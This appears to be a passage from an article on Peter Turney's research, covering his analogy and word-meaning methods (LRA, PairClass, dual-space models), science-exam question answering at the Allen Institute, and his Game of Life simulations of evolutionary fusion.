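He also tried LRA on 600 two-word phrases that other researchers had sorted into 30 kinds of relation. For example, in "flu virus" the virus causes the flu, while in "laser printer" the laser is an instrument. LRA gave each phrase the label of the phrase most similar to it and got 39.8% right, compared with 27.8% for the first system and 8.2% for always guessing the largest class. With the 30 relations merged into five groups, LRA got 58.0% right, compared with 45.7% for the first system and 43.3% for always guessing the largest group.

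### What "human-level" means here

*Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis*, an earlier report on LRA, bases the claim in its title on an average human score of 57%. Nobody had given these 374 questions to a group of students, so the figure is an estimate based on how college-bound high school seniors did on all the verbal questions in the SAT, only some of which were analogies. Turney assumed that the analogies were about as hard as the rest.

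The estimate may understate LRA's performance relative to people. The publisher of the official tests suggested that analogies were somewhat harder than other verbal questions, which would put the true human average below 57%. LRA also did better on the 190 questions from official SAT tests (61.1%) than on the other 184 (51.1%). However, the margin of error for its overall score runs from 51.0% to 61.2%, which includes 57% but also scores clearly below it.

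So LRA was about as accurate as an average applicant at choosing among five pairs. This is much narrower than human-level analogy, because LRA was given both words of every pair and did not have to think of an analogy or use one to solve a problem. Turney thought its error rate might still be too high for practical use.

### Four tasks and whole systems of terms

He next tried to treat other problems of word meaning as analogies. In *A Uniform Approach to Analogies, Synonyms, Antonyms, and Associations* (2008), Turney argued that building a separate program for each problem was inefficient. Two words are synonyms if they are related like "levied" and "imposed", and antonyms if they are related like "black" and "white". His new program, PairClass, again describes each pair by the patterns that join its words, but it learns from labelled examples.

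The SAT questions did not fit this design well, because each gives only one example of the relation it asks about. PairClass therefore takes a second pair from another question, treats it as an example of a different relation, and learns from the two. It repeats this ten times with different second pairs and averages the results.

| Task | PairClass | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 374 SAT analogy questions | 52.1% | 20% |
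| 80 TOEFL synonym questions | 76.2% | 25% |
| 136 pairs, synonyms or antonyms | 75.0% | 65.4% |
| 144 pairs, similar, associated or both | 77.1% | 33.3% |

The third task addresses an old weakness of PMI-IR, which could mistake opposites for synonyms. PairClass does only modestly better than guessing on it. On the TOEFL questions, PairClass got only two more right than PMI-IR had in 2001, even though it had labelled questions to learn from. A combination of four specialised methods had already reached 97.5%. Turney argued for PairClass on the basis of the range of tasks it could handle. *Analogy perception applied to seven tests of word comprehension* (2011) extends it to seven tests and describes it as "competitive, but not the best system".

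Many analogies involve more than two pairs. *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (Turney, 2008) discusses the analogy between the solar system and the atom, in which the sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planets to electrons. The leading program for such problems, the Structure Mapping Engine, needed a person to write out the facts in a formal language first. Critics, including Robert French, said that this person was doing most of the hard work.

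Turney's program needs only two lists of terms. It tries every way of matching them one to one, and picks the mapping *M* with the highest total

Σ sim(*a*ᵢ:*a*ⱼ, *M*(*a*ᵢ):*M*(*a*ⱼ))

over all pairs of terms *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ in the first list, where sim is relational similarity from a simplified LRA. If sun:planet is like nucleus:electron, that raises the total for every mapping that matches sun to nucleus and planet to electron. Seven terms allow 5,040 mappings and nine allow 362,880, few enough to check them all.

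On twenty problems, ten from science and ten from everyday metaphors, the program matched 91.5% of the terms as Turney intended. His colleagues agreed with him on 87.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The best alternative method he tried got 76.8%. But Turney had created the problems himself, and the lists contained only terms that have a partner. A person therefore still chose which features of the solar system were relevant, which is a large part of making the analogy.

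### "From Frequency to Meaning"

By this time many researchers were using tables of word counts, often for different purposes. *From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010) organised this work into three kinds, according to what the rows and columns of the table stand for. Patrick Pantel, then at Yahoo! Labs, had helped to develop one of the three.

| Table | Rows | Columns | What it measures |
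|---|---|---|---|
| Term–document | Words | Documents | Similar columns indicate documents on similar topics |
| Word–context | Words | Nearby words or other contexts | Similar rows indicate words with similar meanings |
| Pair–pattern | Word pairs | Joining patterns | Similar rows indicate similar relations, and similar columns indicate patterns with similar meanings |

The term–document table came from search engines, which treat a query as a very short document and look for the closest columns. The table can also help grade essays by comparing them with good ones. Comparing rows instead of columns measures word similarity, and researchers then found that they didn't need a whole document as context. LSA had used passages averaging 151 words. Reinhard Rapp counted only the two words on either side of each word and scored 92.5% on the TOEFL questions, far better than LSA.

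LRA compares the rows of a pair–pattern table. Pantel and Dekang Lin had earlier compared the columns of such a table and found that "X solves Y" means much the same as "Y is resolved in X". Turney and Pantel argued that the choice of table matters more than the mathematics applied to it, because the table determines what a program can measure.

They acknowledged what such tables left out. The first two kinds usually ignore word order, so they don't distinguish "house boat" from "boat house". Nobody yet knew how to represent arbitrary logical statements as vectors. The largest open question was whether patterns of word use are enough to work out what people mean. Turney and Pantel had no strong argument either way, but they thought the field was far from its limits and that vectors might one day capture all of meaning.

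In the survey, Turney and Pantel also limited the term "vector space model" to models whose numbers came from frequencies, such as how often a word appears in a context. That definition became awkward three years later, when the most popular word vectors came from neural networks trained to make predictions.

### Separate spaces for topic and role

Turney addressed the problem of word order in *Domain and Function* (2012). LRA accounts for order, but it needs a row for every word pair, and a vocabulary of *N* words has about *N*² pairs. The words in most pairs never appear together in any text. People can still understand a new phrase if they know its words, so he wanted a method that stored only single words.

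He gave each word two vectors. The first describes its *domain*, or topic, using the nearest nouns, and the second describes its *function*, or role, using patterns that link it to nearby verbs. "Carpenter" and "wood" share a domain, while "carpenter" and "mason" share a function. In a good analogy *a*:*b*::*c*:*d*, *a* and *b* share a domain, as do *c* and *d*, while *a* and *c* share a function, as do *b* and *d*.

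The two vectors also help with phrases. A "dog house" is a kennel, which is similar in domain to both "dog" and "house" but similar in function only to "house". Turney compares the individual words and combines the results with a formula suited to the task, without building a vector for the phrase. This allows him to distinguish "boat house" from "house boat".

This dual-space model scored 51.1% on the SAT questions. A second test involved picking the single word that matches a two-word phrase, such as "fairyland" for "fantasy world". The model scored 58.3% with seven choices, about the same as multiplying the two words' vectors (57.5%). When the test also included the phrases in reverse order, the dual-space model scored 41.5% and multiplication scored 27.4%.

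Turney had to write a new formula for each task. In *Distributional Semantics Beyond Words*, Turney (2013) replaced the formulas with SuperSim, a program that learns from labelled examples how to combine the similarities. He also gave it word frequencies and PMI values. SuperSim scored 54.8% on the SAT questions, taking a few minutes rather than nine days, and 75.9% on the phrases. It scored 68.0% on the reversed-order test, but only 52.3% without the PMI values.

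On analogies, SuperSim's lead over the dual-space model could be due to chance, and SuperSim scored slightly below LRA even though LRA had used no labelled questions. None of Turney's later methods beat LRA's 56% on this test, but they gained speed, range and the ability to handle unfamiliar combinations of words.

### Word embeddings and PMI

*Distributional Semantics Beyond Words* includes an early comparison of SuperSim with neural networks. Both were used to rate how typical a word pair is of its relation, for example how well flower:tulip represents a class and its member. SuperSim's scores had a correlation of 0.408 with human ratings, compared with 0.275 for vectors that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had taken from a neural network. Turney had trained SuperSim on analogy questions, but the vectors had no such training.

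Such vectors, called *word embeddings*, nevertheless became dominant in the field. Later in 2013 Mikolov's group at Google released word2vec, a fast program for producing them. The embeddings became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". This method needs only one vector per word, so it avoids LRA's problem with the number of pairs.

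The main version of word2vec learns by telling real neighbours from false ones. For each word *w* and real neighbour *c* in the text, it draws *k* random words as false neighbours. It then adjusts the vectors so that the product *w*·*c* is high for real pairs and low for false ones. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), proved that if the vectors have enough dimensions, the best possible result is

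*w*·*c* = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*

Real pairs occur as often as the two words appear together, while false pairs occur *k* times as often as the words would appear together by chance. Training pushes *w*·*c* towards the logarithm of the ratio of these two frequencies, which is PMI minus a constant. The vectors have only a few hundred dimensions, so word2vec produces a compressed approximation of a PMI table, much as LSA compresses a table of counts with SVD.

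The proof showed that the numbers in embeddings depend on frequencies, so embeddings could fit Turney and Pantel's definition after all. Even so, Levy and Goldberg found that the methods performed differently, with SVD doing at least as well as word2vec on word similarity but worse on analogies. They suspected this was because word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs.

### Language models and the meaning of a score

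Language models later passed the applicants' average of 57% on SAT analogies, which LRA had almost reached. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, got 65.2%, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026). Researchers now argue more about what such scores show. That paper is an attempt to rank programs by how plausible they are as models of human thought, which a percentage of correct answers cannot establish.

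A program can be nearly as accurate as people and still have trouble with different problems. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test with 18 short stories, each paired with one analogous story and one false match. Vectors from BERT, a 2018 language model, picked the right story 78% of the time, compared with 84.7% for people. But how clearly BERT's vectors separated the two candidates did not correlate with how many people got the problem right (−0.03). With only 18 problems, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

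Multiple-choice questions also don't show what a model would answer on its own. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, completed 846 word analogies that people had also completed. Each model answered every item 40 times, using four wordings of the question. People then rated the quality of both sets of answers, because an answer that few humans give may be either a mistake or an improvement. The researchers interpret the results as support for the idea behind the "king" and "queen" arithmetic, that the four words of a good analogy form a parallelogram in a space of meanings.

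## Science exams, simulated evolution and public writing, 2015 to the present

In 2015 Turney joined the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, where the Aristo project aimed to build a program that could pass school science exams. He had tested his programs on multiple-choice questions for years, but science questions depend on facts about the world, and a program may get them wrong even if it correctly models how the words are related.

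### A program for fourth-grade science

*Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, including Turney, 2016) describes a program built to answer questions from New York's Regents science exam for fourth grade, when pupils are about nine. The program works at three levels. Retrieval searches a large body of text for passages that match the question and one of the choices. Statistics on the text measure how closely the wording of the question and the choice are connected. Inference draws conclusions from a store of facts that people built with some automatic help.

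Turney (2017) explains in *Leveraging Term Banks for Answering Complex Questions* that the program combined five solvers. Three relied on text, one on if-then rules and one on tables of facts. *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge*, by Khashabi, Khot and colleagues, describes a program that can link facts from separate tables. For example, such a program might conclude that a nail conducts electricity because one table lists nails as iron and another lists iron as a conductor.

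The combined program scored 71.3% on six years of exams it had not seen, excluding questions that had diagrams or needed a written answer. An earlier program, which attached probabilities to logical rules, had scored 47.5% and done no better than a plain text search. All five solvers contributed significantly to the result.

### The Allen AI Science Challenge

The institute also held an open competition on eighth-grade science, which pupils take at about 13. It ran from October 2015 to February 2016 on Kaggle, a website for data competitions. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016), which Turney again co-wrote, reports that 780 teams took part and 170 submitted a final program.

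The teams received 2,500 training questions. The final test had 21,298 questions, but only 2,583 were real. The organisers generated the rest automatically so that nobody could cheat by answering by hand. Random guessing would have scored 25%, and a simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%.

The best score was 59.31%, and the top three were within about one percentage point of each other. The winner, Chaim Linhart, combined 15 models that used text searches and clues from the form of the question, such as its length or whether "none of the above" was a choice. He estimated that the searches alone could reach about 55%. The runners-up used PMI, among other measures, to connect questions with answers.

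All three winning programs failed a question about what earthquakes tell scientists about the planet's history. The right answer was that the continents are continually moving. Another choice was that dinosaurs died out about 65 million years ago, which is true but unrelated to earthquakes. The winners thought a program would need to reason with scientific knowledge to score 80% or more.

### Exams instead of the Turing test

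Turney had argued in 2001 that the Turing test demands a specifically human kind of intelligence. He and his co-authors now gave three practical reasons for preferring exams. The Turing test is poorly defined, because the result depends on the judge and the questions allowed. Simple programs can fool people by retrieving ready-made sentences. The test is also pass-or-fail, so researchers cannot use it to see whether they are making progress.

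An exam gives a score, and its questions range from easy to hard. One question in the challenge asked how many chromosomes a human body cell contains, which a program can look up. Another asked how a city could encourage people to save energy. To choose the correct answer, lower bus and subway fares, a program has to connect prices with people's behaviour and behaviour with fuel use. In *Elementary School Science and Math Tests as a Driver for AI*, Clark likewise valued exams because many questions go beyond what a text explicitly states.

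Schoenick and colleagues did not regard the exam as a full test of intelligence. It also allows a mild version of the trickery they objected to in the Turing test. Linhart estimated that his program gained about four points from the form of the questions, which has little to do with science.

### A glossary as a guide

Turney's own attempt at these exams, Multivex, relies on a glossary. He assumed that some key concept connects each question to its best answer. One question is why earthquakes are more frequent in California than in Massachusetts, and the right answer is that California lies on the boundary of two crustal plates. The term "earthquakes" connects the question to this answer, because sentences about earthquakes often mention boundaries and plates.

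Turney collected 9,009 terms from science glossaries, mostly on school websites. For each term, Multivex gathers up to 50,000 sentences containing it from a corpus of about 50 billion words. It records the words in those sentences and the pairs of words that occur within ten words of each other. A pair such as "boundary" and "earthquake" gets a high weight if it is frequent in the sentences for one term and appears with few other terms.

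To answer a question, Multivex scores each choice with the term that connects it best to the question:

score(choice) = highest value, over all terms *t*, of score(question, choice | *t*)

Multivex scores each term by averaging eight measures of how well the wording of the question and the choice fits the sentences for that term. To save time, it uses the quickest measures to narrow the 9,009 terms to ten, then four, then one. It takes about five seconds per question on a desktop computer and needs no labelled questions.

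Multivex got 51.8% of 2,969 elementary and middle school questions right, a small but statistically significant gain over the 49.1% scored by a standard search program using the same text. Turney was more surprised that sparse vectors, with millions of entries that are mostly zero, worked better than dense ones. His first versions had used dense vectors, which have a few hundred numbers, like those from SVD or word2vec. When he put SVD back into the step that selects the terms, the score fell to 47.6% in one version and 48.8% in another. With word2vec it was 43.7% or 46.5%, though those vectors came from news articles, which may explain part of the drop.

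Turney explained that compression smooths away rare events. This helps with synonyms, where the general use of a word matters, but a scientific fact often depends on a rare combination such as "crustal plates". More than 98% of the columns in his main table stood for pairs of words, and at least half of those pairs appeared with only one term. He expected that researchers would have to switch from dense to sparse vectors as they moved from word meanings to sentence meanings.

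### How the exams fell

Aristo later passed the eighth-grade Regents exam and scored over 83% on the twelfth-grade exam, as Clark, Etzioni and colleagues reported in *From ‘F’ to ‘A’ on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019). Both results covered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Turney had left the institute in 2017 and was not an author.

Most of the improvement came from language models, which rely on dense vectors, so the field did not develop as Turney had expected. However, he had also suggested that a neural network with "attention", a way of focusing on the most relevant words, might do better than Multivex, and attention is central to the language models that succeeded.

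The scores showed clear progress from 2016 to 2019, which was one thing Schoenick and colleagues wanted from the exams. But the winners of the challenge had expected that a score above 80% would require deeper reasoning, and no one can tell from the score alone whether Aristo reasoned or found a better way to use patterns in text. Clark and colleagues called the result a milestone rather than a full solution to question answering. A fixed exam also stops measuring progress once programs do well on it. In 2018 researchers had already released the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a collection of science exam questions divided into an easy set and a harder set of questions that both a search program and a program based on PMI got wrong.

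### Why variation, heredity and selection are not enough

After leaving the institute, Turney returned to simulated evolution. His papers on the subject, listed under *Artificial Life*, go back to 1999. Between 2002 and 2006 he, Arnold Smith and Robert Ewaschuk published work on simulated machines that copy themselves. They began with JohnnyVon, a set of these automata in a continuous two-dimensional space, and later turned to machines that assemble themselves into meshes and to possible uses in manufacturing.

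Simulated evolution often stagnates, a problem Turney (2018) addresses in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*. A simulation can meet the three standard conditions for evolution by natural selection (variation, heredity and differences in the number of offspring) and still reach a point where running it longer achieves little. *Open-ended evolution*, by contrast, keeps producing new kinds of organisms.

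Turney argues that the standard account assumes two fixed levels, individuals and the species they belong to, and so cannot explain how single cells became parts of animals, after which selection acted on the whole animal. He draws on Herbert Simon's argument that complex systems evolve from stable parts, which Turney had put into mathematical form in a 1989 philosophy paper.

He proposes five conditions. Three of them (reproduction, heritable variation and differences in fitness) broaden the standard account. The other two are new:

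- **Fission and fusion.** A whole can split into its parts, and separate things can combine to become parts of a new whole.
- **Cooperation.** Some mechanism must lead the parts to give up some of their own reproductive success for the benefit of the whole.

Mitochondria, which supply energy to cells, illustrate both. They were once independent organisms that ended up inside other cells. Some of their genes later moved into the host's genome, which keeps the two together. Cancer is a failure of cooperation, in which cells multiply at the expense of the body.

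Turney checked the conditions against fifteen major transitions. Seven were biological, such as the origin of chromosomes, seven were cultural, such as the adoption of the plough, and one was human language. He found fusion and cooperation in most of them, but fission played little part. He concluded that the five conditions are sufficient to account for the transitions.

The evidence for this is weak, because Turney looked only at transitions that had happened and decided for himself what counted as fusion, a term he applied both to one cell living inside another and to the growth of larger farming societies. A better test would be to build a system that meets the conditions and see what evolves, which he named as the next step.

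### Patterns that compete and fuse

In *Symbiosis Promotes Fitness Improvements in the Game of Life*, Turney (2019) tests fusion in a simulation. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. The starting pattern determines everything that follows, so Turney compares it to a genome.

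In the two-player version, called the Immigration Game, one starting pattern is red and the other is blue. A new cell takes the colour of most of its three live neighbours. The pattern whose colour gains more cells by the end of the game wins.

Each run begins with 200 random patterns and produces 20,000 offspring. For each birth, the program usually picks two patterns at random and copies the one with the better record. The offspring replaces the weakest pattern in the population. Turney added features one layer at a time to see what each contributed:

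1. **Copying.** Offspring differ from their parent by one or more flipped cells, and every pattern stays within a 5 × 5 square.
2. **Changing size.** A pattern can also gain or lose a row or column.
3. **Sex.** Two similar patterns can produce offspring that combine part of one with part of the other.
4. **Fusion and fission.** In one birth in 200, the program joins two patterns side by side with an empty column between them. They then compete and reproduce as a unit. In one birth in 100, a pattern splits and the program discards one part.

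A pattern's record against its own population cannot show progress, because the other patterns improve too and the average is always 50%. Turney therefore tested the fittest patterns against random ones of the same size and density. He also matched the best pattern from each run against 29 patterns that people had designed for the Game of Life.

| Version | Average area, in cells | Wins against random patterns | Wins against human designs |
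|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 25.0 | 74.3% | 47% |
| With changes in size | 32.8 | 84.6% | 51% |
| With sex | 29.5 | 81.0% | 52% |
| With fusion and fission | 94.1 | 93.6% | 73% |

Adding fusion clearly increased fitness, even though it was rare and only half as likely as fission. Sex gave no significant benefit, which Turney called a puzzle. Most of the human designs were not made for this game, which makes the comparison with them less impressive. The evolved patterns won only 3% of games against a design intended to fill space quickly.

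Most fusions were harmful. An average run had about 44 fusions, and the new whole was fitter than both of its parts in only 15% of them. When Turney allowed only those beneficial fusions, runs reached about the same fitness (94.4%) with an average of 5.4 fusions. He concluded that mutual benefit drives the improvement.

A second experiment makes this less certain. Turney scrambled the cells of one partner before each fusion, which destroyed its structure but kept its size. After 30 generations, these patterns won 83.7% of the time, against 90.3% for normal fusion. By generation 100, the figures were 92.7% and 93.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the long-term benefit may therefore come from the extra space, which later mutations can fill with something useful.

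Turney replies that size alone cannot explain the wins, because the random opponents were just as large. This shows that the evolved patterns had useful structure, but not that they needed fusion to develop it. Patterns that evolved without fusion stayed much smaller, and he did not test a version that let them grow as quickly by other means.

He also looked for signs of open-ended evolution by comparing the fittest patterns in each generation *n* with those of every earlier generation *i*:

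*f*ₙ = Σ (2*p*ᵢₙ − 1), for all *i* < *n*

Here *p*ᵢₙ is the probability that the newer patterns win. Each earlier generation adds 1 to the total if the newer patterns always win, 0 if they win half the time, and −1 if they always lose. With fusion, the total rose steadily over 100 generations, and Turney hypothesised that it would keep rising indefinitely. But 100 generations is a short run, and he had to limit the size of the patterns because large ones made the simulation too slow. Patterns can also get better at beating earlier ones without becoming fundamentally new.

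As Turney points out, the model also cannot show that evolution favours cooperation over parasitism. Its fused patterns succeed or fail together, whereas a parasite and its host reproduce separately.

### Later work on the Game of Life

Turney (2020), in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life*, extends the comparison with biology. Autopoiesis is the ability of a living thing to produce and maintain itself, and Turney finds a counterpart in stable structures such as "still lifes", which do not change from one step to the next. He compares starting patterns that give rise to several different stable structures to multicellular organisms. He describes the model as highly abstract, and these are analogies rather than evidence about how real cells evolved.

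His more recent papers include *Evolution of Spots and Stripes in Cellular Automata* (January 2025). Cellular automata are grid-based systems such as the Game of Life. An undated paper, *Selective Breeding of Cellular Automata using Monochrome and Colourised Games of Life*, describes a way to breed patterns instead of designing them by hand. The program lets a small pattern grow, scores how well the result matches a large target picture, and keeps the changes that improve the match. Turney reports "some success". Because the target is fixed, this is closer to ordinary problem-solving than to open-ended evolution.

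### The blog Apperceptual

Turney also wrote a research blog called *Apperceptual*. In December 2008, Tunkelang recommended it in *Blogs I Read* as one of the best blogs on information retrieval. He wrote that Turney sometimes went more than a month between posts, and that "Open Problems" and "How to Maximize Citations" were two of the most popular posts. In another post, Turney proposed making analogy the central problem in a theory of meaning, and quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that "all meaning comes from analogies". He was then working on the programs that treated synonyms and antonyms as kinds of analogy.

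Turney gave Apperceptual as his affiliation on the 2018 paper about evolution, but now calls himself a research scholar of the Ronin Institute. His views on AI risk, the ethics of AI and the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves far beyond human intelligence, are not clear from the sources consulted.
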